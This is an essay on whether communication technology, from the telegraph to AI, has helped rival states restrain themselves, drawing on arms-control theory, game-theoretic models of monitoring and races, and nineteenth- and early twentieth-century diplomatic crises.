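# Has Better Communication Technology Helped Humanity Restrain Itself? The Record from the Telegraph to AI

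## What collective restraint is and how communication bears on it

Since the first long-distance telegraph cables, people have predicted that faster communication would help rival nations live in peace. In August 1858 a new cable under the Atlantic carried a ninety-eight-word greeting from Queen Victoria to the American president, James Buchanan. It took sixteen and a half hours to send. The historian Gillian Cookson estimates in *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable* that fast steamers and inland wires would have needed perhaps twelve days. In his reply, which The Spectator printed that month, Buchanan hoped the cable would "prove to be a bond of perpetual peace and friendship" between the two countries.

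Later inventions raised the same hope. The radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi said in 1912 that wireless would make war ridiculous, a prediction the magazine Inverse has since criticized. In a 1993 interview archived by Elon University, the computer author Harley Hahn expected the internet, along with trade and television, to make large-scale war "unthinkable". Nicholas Negroponte, a founder of the MIT Media Lab, went further, saying the internet would end nationalism, according to The New Atlantis.

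Artificial intelligence is the newest technology that might help groups restrain themselves. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* argues that near-term AI could make it "much easier for groups to coordinate", and lists helping nations avoid wars as a possible benefit. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research-funding agency ARIA, argues that AI is already sharply reducing the cost of negotiating and enforcing agreements.

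The claim matters now because people inside the AI companies have begun to ask for restraint on AI itself. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of those companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Two months later, *People must remain in control of the future*, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, proposed shared safety standards. If the optimists are right, AI could supply some of the tools needed to slow its own development.

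### What the term covers

Collective restraint means that several parties each refrain from something that would benefit them individually, because all would be worse off if everyone did it. In a village that depends on one fishing ground, for example, any single boat gains by staying out an extra day, but if every boat does so, the fish disappear. Such villages often avoid this. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier's essay on AI and bargaining, cites Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that govern fisheries and forests through their own local rules.

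The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987 is an international example of collective restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union each gave up a class of missile that it would have preferred to keep while the other disarmed.

Much of the theory of restraint between states comes from the study of arms control. The standard definition comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). According to Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, they defined arms control as all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, or to reduce the political and economic costs of being ready for it. They started from the observation that a country's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and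 opposition" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). Both sides want to avoid accidental war and the expense of military competition.

The definition of arms control is based on aims, so it fits collective restraint only loosely. A telephone line between two capitals counts as arms control although nobody gives anything up. The abstract of *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in the journal *Operations Research*, leaves open whether arms control must reduce the level of armament. A limit on a pollutant is collective restraint but has nothing to do with armies.

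Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Her count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, where the restraint was hardly collective. It leaves out unwritten restraint. She notes that states that already trust each other's incentives can hold back informally, without having to check on each other.

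### Three situations

Restraint fails for different reasons, and better communication does much more about some of them than about others.

Sometimes the parties want the same thing and lack only assurance that the others will cooperate. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explains this with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag if all of them hold their posts, and each would rather have a share of the stag than anything else. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter would leave only if he suspected that someone else would, perhaps through misunderstanding or a lapse of self-control. Talking often resolves such doubts, but Jervis points out that a hunter who voices his suspicions gives the others a reason to suspect him, which can break up a hunt that would otherwise have succeeded.

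In other cases the parties are tempted to cheat, because each would most like the others to refrain while it carries on. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, and if the parties meet only once, cheating is the only rational choice. Jervis explains that when they expect to deal with each other indefinitely, each will give up its power to cheat if the others lose theirs. Promises offer little assurance, since a party that plans to cheat will promise as readily as one that does not. The parties need a way to catch cheating in time. Vaynman writes that states can often develop weapons in secret, and that a state that wrongly counts on restraint may lose more than it would have spent on arming. Much therefore depends on the detection lag, the time between the start of cheating and its discovery. Jervis adds that a state that can survive being cheated for a while need not arm out of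 fear, and can wait to see what the other side does.

A race is a contest in which each party speeds up or arms mainly because it fears that the others will get ahead. It can start from weak assurance or from temptation, but once it is under way, rank and timing matter in themselves. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum in which W. G. Nicholson considered a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up where it began. Nicholson concluded that, on balance, Britain should build. As Jervis observes, he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. London could telegraph St Petersburg in 1903, but this did not help because Nicholson had not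 thought of proposing mutual restraint.

Even sincere reassurance may fail in a race. Between the world wars, the British politician Ramsay MacDonald, explaining Britain's naval policy to the Japanese, said that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure." Jervis accepts the remark as sincere but says it missed the point, because a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also threaten any country with a coast. He calls this the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, whatever it intends.

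Writers on AI disagree about which of these situations the United States and China are in. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is rational for each state. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. That is close to the stag hunt, and reliable monitoring would do much to solve it. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, describes something nearer to a race. He argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten China's trade. If Salib is right, better monitoring will help much less, because the state that is behind objects to the terms of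 the deal.

### Four things a communication technology can do

Communication technology, in the wide sense that includes instruments for collecting information as well as for sending it, bears on restraint in four ways.

Communication technology lets parties clear up a misunderstanding in hours instead of weeks, or make the offer that Nicholson left off his list. Talking helps most when only assurance is missing. It does little to solve the commitment problem, which arises when a party cannot credibly promise to keep a deal that it will later gain by breaking. Jervis writes that even leaders committed to peace cannot bind their successors.

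Communication also lets parties watch each other. Monitoring means collecting information about what others are doing, and verification means using it to judge whether they are keeping an agreement. A state may rely on its own satellites, sensors and interception, which diplomats call national technical means, or it may send people into the other side's facilities for on-site inspection. Vaynman writes that more intrusive measures increase both the chance and the speed of catching a violation.

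Inspections also expose secrets that an enemy could use, a problem called the transparency–security trade-off. In 1988 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, told colleagues planning a treaty with Moscow that they would have to balance the inspections they demanded against their own security. An agreement that detects too little or reveals too much can leave a state worse off than no agreement, and researchers use formal models of arms control to try to work out when that happens.

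Citizens can use the same technology to organise and press their governments to hold back, or to get to know people whom their governments treat as enemies. An article that ICT4Peace reposted describes how Onnik Krikorian, a British editor with an Armenian name, could not travel to Azerbaijan and had trouble making contacts there online. In 2008 he met four Azeri bloggers at a conference in Tbilisi. They then accepted him as a friend on Facebook, and other Azeris did the same. The conference started these friendships, and Facebook helped sustain them. Groups can also organise for bad purposes. Forethought, despite its optimism, warns that tools for confidential coordination could help people fix prices, run crime rings and even plot coups.

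Finally, governments use communication technology to command their forces and persuade their publics, which can work directly against restraint. A telegraph line can carry mobilisation orders as well as conciliatory notes. Faster command leaves the other side less time to find out what is going on, and a government that has spent months stirring up its public will find it harder to win support for concessions. Buchanan seems to have seen part of the danger. In the message where he hoped for perpetual peace, he also asked whether the nations of Christendom would declare the cable neutral for ever and its traffic sacred even during hostilities, so he evidently expected that wars would continue.

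### How to judge whether a technology helped

Because one invention can do all of this at once, a claim that it helped needs three separate tests.

One test is whether the technology made possible an agreement that was out of reach before. There should be some sign that the parties wanted a deal and that the technology removed an obstacle, not just that diplomats found it convenient. In September 1987, three months before the missile treaty was signed, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room with a list of unsettled issues. Vaynman reports that the top issue was how to make sure the Soviets complied. A tool that solved that problem would have a good claim to pass the test.

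Some scholars and officials doubt that treaties change behaviour, and think they only write down what powerful states already want to do. Vaynman describes this view and deliberately leaves it unsettled. It cannot be dismissed, because a government can readily sign a ban on a weapon it never wanted and then comply perfectly.

The same technology may also have added to the pressure that had to be restrained. A rocket that can lift a camera into orbit can also carry a warhead, so the camera's contribution to restraint has to be weighed against the danger the warhead added, even though most histories cover them in separate chapters.

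The evidence for all three tests is poor, mainly because there is only one history, and nobody can rerun the twentieth century without radio. New technologies also arrive alongside political change, and the missile treaty shows how hard it is to separate their effects. Vaynman's explanation of the treaty is mostly political. The Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections had weakened Reagan, and new leaders were coming to power in Moscow, so each side became less sure what the other wanted. She argues that this uncertainty made it worth gambling on cooperation, but only with intensive monitoring to guard against cheating. On this reading, the treaty needed both the political upheaval and the means of checking compliance, and nobody knows how much each contributed.

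Success is also hard to see. An avoided war leaves no battlefield to study, and an unbuilt weapon looks the same whether a treaty stopped it or nobody wanted it. Undiscovered cheating looks like compliance. The list of treaties is probably biased too, because negotiators prefer to ban what they can check, which makes monitoring look more decisive than it was. Counting wars settles little either. David Weinberger, on the blog Everything Is Miscellaneous, concedes that the 150 years between the telegraph and the internet were "unimaginably bloody". He takes this as proof that communication technology does not bring peace by itself, but adds that it may still be an instrument of peace. Narrower evidence is more useful, such as what negotiators asked for and when they gave way, or cases in which the technology was ready but no agreement followed.

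### Three answers

One answer is that better communication helps humanity restrain itself. Hahn and Negroponte argued this about the internet, and Forethought and Obadia make a more careful version of the argument for AI. Their reasoning is economic. Many bargains that would benefit everyone never happen because the terms are too hard to find and enforce, so easier negotiation and checking should produce more bargains.

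Others say that better communication does not help. *The Economist* argued this about the internet in *What the Internet cannot do* (2000), which opens with Victorian enthusiasts declaring that "old prejudices and hostilities" could not survive the Atlantic cable. Techdirt's short notice of the article, also titled *What the Internet Cannot Do*, concludes that the telegraph, the aeroplane and the radio never rid the world of war. Inverse's piece on Marconi attributes the problem to people's inability to agree, which it says better infrastructure does not fix.

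The remaining answer is that the effect of communication on restraint depends on how it is used. The article about Krikorian contains a similar remark, that the internet, like the telegraph, "does nothing on its own". If the stronger form of this answer is right, monitoring should help rivals restrain themselves when they are tempted to cheat, talk should help when they lack assurance, and faster command and propaganda should make races worse. Someone who thinks that communication simply helps would expect agreements to follow each new invention, whatever its use. A sceptic would expect agreements to follow changes of government and the ends of wars, regardless of new inventions.

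## When better information helps an agreement and when it hurts

A serious theory supports the hope that communication prevents war. Fighting is expensive, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end would both do better to agree on that outcome beforehand. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) examines why rational governments sometimes miss such bargains. In one example, two states quarrel over $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives them more than that. If both feel certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both.

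### What talk can settle

Fearon traces most of these failures to private information and commitment problems. Private information means that each government knows things about its own strength and will to fight that the other does not, and has reasons to lie about them. In February 1904 the Japanese chief of staff put the odds of beating Russia at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and conceded little over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's estimate was better informed, because it had good intelligence on Russian forces and had recently reformed its own army. But the Russians had no reason to believe unsupported claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and a convincing explanation would have revealed the plan of attack.

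If a state demanded less whenever its opponent said it would fight, every opponent would say so, and the statement would carry no information. In Fearon's model, letting a state announce what it would fight for does not change the risk of war. Announcements become believable when a state backs them with steps it would be reluctant to take if it were bluffing, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance, but those steps can themselves bring war closer. A faster cable only delivers the same unconvincing message sooner. An instrument that counts a rival's ships is more useful because nobody has to take the rival's word, though it reveals little about the rival's willingness to fight.

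Commitment problems can arise even when both sides know everything. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can credibly promise not to. A state that is growing stronger also has trouble credibly promising its neighbours that it will not use its strength against them later, so they may attack while they still can.

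Better information helps when a state can break its promise only in secret, because the others' ability to catch it can replace trust. It helps much less when a state grows stronger in full view and then asks for better terms. Before 1914, for example, Russia might have promised not to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Fearon points out that even if Austria could have monitored that promise, it would have had to give way once Russia was stronger. He is much more optimistic about the stag hunt, where the parties lack only assurance that the others will cooperate, and thinks it farfetched that two states would fail to resolve that by talking.

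Laboratory evidence is more favourable to communication than Fearon's theory is. Since the 1950s, experimenters have put volunteers into social dilemmas, games built like the village fishery. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 35 years of these experiments and found that communication raised cooperation significantly. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 effect sizes and put the average effect at d = 1.01. Here d is the difference between the average cooperation of groups that could communicate and groups that could not, measured in standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average member of a talking group cooperates more than about 84 per cent of the people in silent groups. *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 effect sizes, found average effects of 0.51 for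 rewards and 0.70 for punishments. The experiments differ, so the comparison is rough, but communication seems to raise cooperation at least as much as rewards or punishments do.

The medium matters a great deal, however. Balliet found an effect of 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and only 0.46 for written messages. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) suggests why. In its experiment, face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and the paper attributes roughly 74 per cent of that increase to "type recognition", in which players used the conversation to judge whether their partner was cooperative and then acted on that judgement. A telegram gives the reader little to judge by. Governments also have far more practice at concealment than volunteers do, and much more to gain from it, so the laboratory figures probably overstate how much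 talking helps diplomacy.

### How quickly cheating must come to light

A little algebra shows how short the detection lag must be to deter cheating. Suppose that cheating earns a state an extra g in every period until the others find out, which takes L periods. They then retaliate, and the cheat is worse off by h in every later period, for ever. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the state puts on the next period compared with the present one. (This d has nothing to do with the effect size above.) The gains from cheating add up to g(1 − d^L)/(1 − d), and the later losses to h·d^L/(1 − d). The state does at least as well by holding back when the losses match or exceed the gains, which simplifies to:

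d^L ≥ g/(g + h)

If d = 0.9, g = 4 and h = 1, the right-hand side is 0.8. With a lag of two periods, the left-hand side is 0.81 and restraint just holds, because a cheat would gain 7.6 and lose 8.1. With a lag of three periods, the left-hand side falls to 0.729 and the agreement collapses, because a cheat would gain 10.84 and lose only 7.29. Doubling the retaliation to h = 2 preserves the agreement at a lag of three periods but not at four. A more patient state, with d = 0.95, would hold back even at a lag of four periods under the original penalty of h = 1.

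The inequality sets a threshold. A sensor that cut the lag from twelve periods to four would be a major technical advance but would leave this agreement impossible, while a modest improvement from three periods to two would make it possible. The historical record therefore need not show agreements increasing in proportion to progress in instruments. The inequality applies only if the others can still retaliate once they know about the cheating. If cheating wins the contest outright before anyone notices, h never occurs.

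### Why sooner is not always better

Parties to an agreement should want accurate information as early as possible. But in 1991 the economists Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed, in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, that reporting noisy information sooner can reduce cooperation.

An invented example shows why. Two states share a sensor that sounds an alarm in half of the months when somebody cheats and in a tenth of the months when nobody does. The alarm does not show who cheated, so any retaliation hurts both. A state gains 4 by cheating for one month. If the sensor reports monthly, cheating raises the chance of retaliation by 40 percentage points, so each side must lose 10 from retaliation for it to deter cheating. Even when nobody cheats, false alarms then trigger retaliation in one month out of ten, an average loss of 1 a month for each state.

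If the sensor instead reports only every second month, and the states retaliate only when both months show an alarm, two innocent months produce a double alarm one time in a hundred. Cheating in one of them raises that to five in a hundred. The retaliation must now inflict a loss of 100 to deter cheating, but it falls on the innocent so rarely that their average loss is 1 every two months, half as much as before. The delay matters because if the states could see a clean first-month result early, either could cheat in the second month without risk.

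The example ignores discounting and requires patient parties who can impose a very large penalty. If an accurate instrument is available, there is no reason to prefer a slower one. But where instruments often mistake innocent events for violations, letting evidence accumulate before accusing anyone can preserve an agreement that instant alarms would destroy.

### Inspections and secrets

Even accurate, prompt information can be unwelcome because of the transparency–security trade-off, which *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models with two states. The first might arm, and the second might respond by going to war or by arming too. In each period, the second state offers terms on the issues in dispute, and the first decides whether to invest in arms. The investment succeeds with some probability, and if it fails, the second state might still detect the attempt. The first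 state can open itself to inspection, which makes detection more likely but also improves the second state's prospects in a war.

With no deal, the first state arms and stays closed. Oddly, it does not stay closed to hide its arming, which everyone in the model expects. It stays closed because openness would weaken it in a fight. Both sides would be better off with a deal in which the first state refrains and gets better terms in return. For such a deal to survive on the watcher's own intelligence alone, this condition must hold:

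d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a period's investment succeeds, τ the chance that the watcher catches a failed attempt, and k the cost of trying. S is the total the two states save by having a deal, and G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new arms than if caught and punished. The left-hand side is the most the cheat can lose, since the watcher can withdraw the benefits of the deal once it catches an attempt or sees the finished weapons. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. With d = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.2, G = 5 and S = 2, the condition holds if the watcher catches at least 24 per cent of failed attempts. A state whose satellites and spies catch only 10 per cent would need on-site inspections as well.

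On-site inspections must also not reveal too much. If the inspecting state learns enough that it would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement, the other state will foresee this and refuse inspections. An agreement with inspections therefore needs enough access to expose cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state.

The model yields three predictions. States will make a deal without inspections when their own intelligence is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. They will make a deal with inspections when their intelligence falls short but inspections reveal little beyond whether a state is complying. They will make no deal when the inspections that one side needs would endanger the other.

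Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow the watcher's response. With perfect monitoring, cheating would leave both sides where they would have been without a deal, so neither risks anything by trying one, and both save the cost of arming while it lasts. The obstacle is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described, because the watcher cannot promise not to use what else it learns.

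It is therefore not enough for a new instrument to detect more. Coe and Vaynman observe that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less checking than a total ban, because a few hidden bombs matter less when both sides keep many. They also find that a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive ingredient of a bomb, needs less inspection than a ban on assembling it into weapons. Production takes place at a few large plants that are hard to disguise, while assembly is quick and small enough to happen at many military bases. A country with a free press and privately owned factories also has fewer secrets for an inspector to stumble on than one whose army runs the plants.

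Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors after 1991, in the failure of most arms limits between the world wars, and in the nuclear bargaining of the Cold War. They chose the cases themselves, but these arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Other scholars have blamed domestic politics for the scarcity of agreements. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks can block a treaty only because the trade-off keeps its inspections too weak to satisfy them. That answer seems too quick, since some politicians would oppose a treaty however strong its inspections were, and the model treats each state as a single rational actor. The model also allows for undetected cheating but not for false alarms, so the problem that Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce identified cannot arise in it.

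### What makes a technology easy to inspect

Two properties of a technology strongly influence the floor and the ceiling on access. Distinguishability, meaning how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use, sets the floor. It depends on the technology's size and shape, whether the military version needs its own factories and bases, and how quickly an owner could convert one version into the other. A warship is hard to disguise as a merchant vessel without making it less useful in combat. A military drone may look just like a commercial one, so inspectors need closer access to tell them apart.

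Integration, the range of jobs that a technology does in the armed forces and the civilian economy, limits how much inspection a country will accept. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one at a drone factory may learn how a whole family of products works, where the country could build more in wartime, and some trade secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
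|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the early 1970s. States have had several workable ways to check limits. | Warships and aircraft. States have relied on their own intelligence or on inspectors with restricted access. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology. States have accepted intrusive inspections because these expose little else. | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons. Attempts at limits have nearly all failed. |

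A technology can move from one box to another. Long-range missiles became easier to tell from space rockets once armies put them in underground silos, and satellites had few uses at first but later gained many. The boxes describe only how hard an agreement would be to check, and governments may not want one.

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that new monitoring tools do not always make arms control easier, because a tool that is better for checking compliance may also be better for spying. She proposes judging each tool by how much it adds to what a state can see on its own, whether its users can show that they control the information it gathers, and how it affects concealment. She applies this to small satellites, drones, AI and 3D printing. States can use satellites without anyone's permission, which can reduce the need for inspectors, but the images may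 also help them pick targets. A host can more easily accept inspectors flying a drone over a base if it can be sure what the camera records. 3D printing may make monitoring harder by letting a state make parts in places where nobody thinks to look. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, similarly thinks that such technologies neither help nor hinder the spread of nuclear weapons on their own.

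### Learning a rival's position in a race

Information also affects states that are racing without an agreement. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as a new biological weapon or an advanced AI system. Each state starts with some level of capability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each unit of care reduces its speed by one unit. The winner uses the technology, and the chance of a disaster that ruins both states is one minus the winner's level of care. For each state, winning safely is worth 1, a safe win by its rival is worth 1 minus η, and a disaster is worth 0, where η measures the enmity between them.

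Learning how far ahead or behind a rival is can raise or lower the danger. A state that finds itself far behind has little reason to take risks, and the leader can then be careful. Two states that find themselves level both take more risks. In the limiting case where the better performer always wins, the leader's care equals the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent when the gap is 0.45 and 90 per cent when it is 0.09.

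Across all possible gaps in capability, whether shared knowledge makes the race safer depends on what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, the degree to which a small lead in performance settles the race. When luck plays a large part, the race is safer if the states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own, because rivals who know they are close gain little by cutting corners and stop doing it. When decisiveness is high and capabilities vary widely enough, the race is more dangerous if the states know each other's capabilities. The race is always at least as safe when neither state knows any capability, even its own, as when each knows only its own.

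They illustrate this with historical cases. Before October 1957, the American satellite programme was a low priority for President Eisenhower and had suffered delays. The Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik changed that, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. Sputnik fits the model fairly well, but South Africa is weaker evidence because it is hard to say which of its neighbours could have raced.

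The states in this model cannot agree to hold back, so information changes only how recklessly they compete. This still matters for treaties, because they can fail. If a treaty's inspectors find that two rivals are almost level and the treaty then breaks down, the rivals may resume racing with more reason to cut corners than they had before.

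## The telegraph, 1844 to 1914

The electric telegraph, which sent coded pulses along a wire, was the first technology to carry news across an ocean faster than a ship. American lines spread from 1844, and the cable of August 1858 briefly joined them to Europe. New York celebrated for weeks, with a torchlight procession, fireworks and at least one 100-gun salute, according to *The Origins of International Agreements and Global Media*. The Times wrote that nothing since Columbus had so enlarged "the sphere of human activity", a line quoted on the title page of Field's *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph*. The Orkney News' *Europe and America are united by Telegraph* (2026) quotes the Bristol Mirror, which expected telegraphs to become "bonds of peace". President Buchanan hoped for perpetual friendship with Britain and wanted the cable to "diffuse religion, civilization, liberty and law" throughout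 the world.

The cable failed within about a month, and American Heritage dates the first lasting one to 1866. The hope survived much longer. In 1911 the British writer Norman Angell argued that "the telegraph and the bank" had made military force economically futile. Müller and Tworek, in *'The telegraph and the bank'*, point out that Angell never explained the telegraph's role in this. Like many people at the time, he assumed that world trade could not run without it. War broke out three years later. Angell had called war futile, not impossible, so its outbreak is stronger evidence against the comfort his readers took from his argument than against the argument itself.

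### What the wire changed

Communication sped up at different times in different places. In 1857 a report of the Indian rebellion took 40 days to get from Lucknow to Trieste, the nearest telegraph station, according to TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics*. Twenty years later a telegram could cross India from Calcutta to Karachi in an hour. By 1903 about 406,000 kilometres of cable lay under the oceans, and the North Atlantic lines alone carried about 10,000 messages a day.

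The price of telegrams kept many officials from using the telegraph. Steury (2004), reviewing *Under the Wire*, a history of telegraphic diplomacy, writes that the American secretary of state, William Seward, sent his first enciphered cable to France in November 1866 and learned that it had cost $19,540.50, three times his annual salary. On 13 July 1914 an American consular official in Budapest, under orders to save money, sent his warnings of war by letter. The letter reached Washington on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.

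Foreign ministries could now send instructions daily, and they made decisions they had once left to ambassadors. Sir Horace Rumbold, a British ambassador in Vienna, complained of the "telegraphic demoralisation" of men who used to act for themselves. Edmund Hammond, the senior official at the Foreign Office in London, thought the telegraph tempted people to answer "off-hand points which had much better be considered". The historian David Paull Nickles draws partly on complaints like these in *Under the Wire* (2003), the book that Steury reviewed. He argues that faster disputes invited more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed governments towards war. Before the telegraph, the public had generally formed its opinion after a crisis was over.

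Steury likes Nickles's *Under the Wire* but thinks it pays too much attention to diplomats' grumbling, since senior ambassadors kept plenty of influence and soon adjusted to the telegraph. Nickles partly agrees. According to Publishers Weekly, he concludes that the telegraph did not always take away diplomats' independence.

The telegraph also made eavesdropping much easier. To read a courier's letters, a spy had to waylay him or break a seal. Telegrams travelled over commercial cables, often through third countries, and every government routinely collected copies of those sent from its own territory. Steury suggests that this practice more or less created the modern intelligence service. It was an early form of national technical means, but before 1914 governments had no arms limits to check and used it to learn each other's plans.

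### The Trent affair, 1861

The strongest evidence that slow communication can keep the peace comes from the American Civil War. On 8 November 1861 a Union captain, Charles Wilkes, acting without orders, stopped the British mail steamer Trent near Cuba and seized two Confederate envoys, James Mason and John Slidell. Union telegraph lines spread the news in mid-November, and Wilkes became a hero in the North, which had found little to celebrate in seven months of war. The news had not yet reached Britain, because the Atlantic cable no longer worked.

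A ship brought the news on 25 November. Two days later a telegram from his legation reached the American minister, Charles Francis Adams, at the ruins of Pontefract Castle, as Whitridge recounts in *The Trent Affair, 1861*. On 28 November the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, told his cabinet he would be damned if he stood for it. By 30 November ministers had drafted a demand for an apology and the envoys' release and sent it to the Queen. Her husband, Prince Albert, who was dying, feared that President Lincoln could not accept the draft. He added to it the hope that Wilkes had acted on his own or had misunderstood his orders.

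The demand left by ship on 1 December. The British minister in Washington, Lord Lyons, raised it informally with Seward on 19 December and delivered it formally on the 23rd, giving the Americans seven days to answer. Lincoln's cabinet agreed on 26 December to free the two men, and they left on 1 January. The news reached London in the second week of January, two months after the seizure.

Rakestraw, in *The Trent Affair*, considers the delay critical in preventing a war, and much happened while the ships were at sea. Albert died on 14 December, and the British public turned to mourning him. On 17 December Adams received Seward's assurance that Wilkes had acted without authority. The British realised how weak Canada's defences were, with several military installations now serving as reformatories and asylums. They also worried about what Napoleon III of France might attempt while they were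 fighting the Americans. In Washington, Senator Charles Sumner warned Lincoln that war would lead Britain and France to recognise the Confederacy, and that the Union would lose its fleet and its blockade of the South.

Not all of this depended on a slow crossing. Albert made his change at once, and he could have made it to a telegram. War with Britain would have been as damaging to the Union in November as in December, though the Americans needed time to recognize this. Delay also did some harm. Early reports of Northern rejoicing convinced newspaper readers in London that Lincoln could never back down. Adams, who had no instructions until mid-December, wrote that he could "infer nothing, assume nothing, imagine nothing". Britain sent more than 11,000 troops to Canada during December, while the news most likely to calm it, that nobody had ordered the seizure, was crossing the ocean by steamer.

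A working cable would have delivered that reassurance quickly, but it would also have delivered the ultimatum while Northern crowds were still cheering, when Lincoln's cabinet seems very unlikely to have given way. On balance the delay probably helped, but mainly because both governments already had good reasons to avoid a war and needed time to act on them.

Nickles also examines the War of 1812, the usual example of a war that faster communication could have prevented. On 16 June 1812 the British government announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions that had angered Americans. Congress declared war two days later without knowing this. But a telegraph cable might not have prevented the war, because the United States had other grievances and kept fighting after the news arrived.

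### The Ems dispatch and Fashoda

The telegraph played a part at nearly every stage of a quarrel between France and Prussia in 1870. Spain was looking for a king and had secretly approached Leopold of Hohenzollern, a relative of King Wilhelm of Prussia. The Spanish envoy telegraphed that he would be back by 26 June, but a cipher clerk's error changed the date to 9 July, so the Spanish parliament went home instead of waiting. When the envoy returned, he had to explain why he wanted the members back, and the secret came out. France learned of it on 3 July and demanded that Leopold withdraw. On 12 July his father withdrew the candidacy on his behalf.

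France then asked Wilhelm to promise that Leopold would never be a candidate again. Wilhelm, who was at the spa town of Ems, refused. He telegraphed an account of his meeting with the French ambassador to his chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, in Berlin, and let him decide whether to publish it. Bismarck asked the generals whether the army was ready. When they said it was, he shortened the king's rambling text until it read like a snub. France declared war on 19 July.

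TheArticle argues that slower communication might have saved the peace, because the king would have written a letter and Bismarck would probably have travelled to Ems, where the two would have drafted something milder. That may well be true of those few days, but Bismarck consulted the army before he touched the text, and the Bonapartists in Paris wanted to humiliate Prussia, so neither side was looking for a way out. Prince Albert also rewrote a dangerous message at short notice, but his changes gave Lincoln room to retreat, while Bismarck's left Napoleon III none.

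The telegraph could also help keep the peace when only one side had access to it. In September 1898 the British general Herbert Kitchener found a small French force under Major Marchand in the fort at Fashoda on the upper Nile, which both empires claimed. Kitchener had a telegraph line to London and falsely reported that Marchand was short of ammunition, cut off and anxious to leave. Marchand had no way to contact Paris, so the French government heard only the British version, and it backed down after much anger in the press.

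TheArticle argues that French opinion would have been very unlikely to allow a retreat if Marchand had been able to telegraph daily accounts of his stand. Britain had alerted its Mediterranean fleet, which must also have influenced the French. Still, the case fits awkwardly with the theory that shared information prevents wars, because the French had bad information and it made concession easier.

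### July 1914

Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia for the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914, but did not deliver its ultimatum until 23 July. It gave Serbia 48 hours to reply and declared war on 28 July. On 29 and 30 July the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and his cousin Tsar Nicholas II of Russia exchanged telegrams signed "Willy" and "Nicky". Some of the telegrams crossed, and CircleID (2014) describes the result as mayhem, with no one knowing exactly what was going on. Nicholas asked why Wilhelm's telegram was friendly when the German ambassador had delivered a message that day in a very different tone. He also suggested sending the dispute to the international court at The Hague, but that did not happen.

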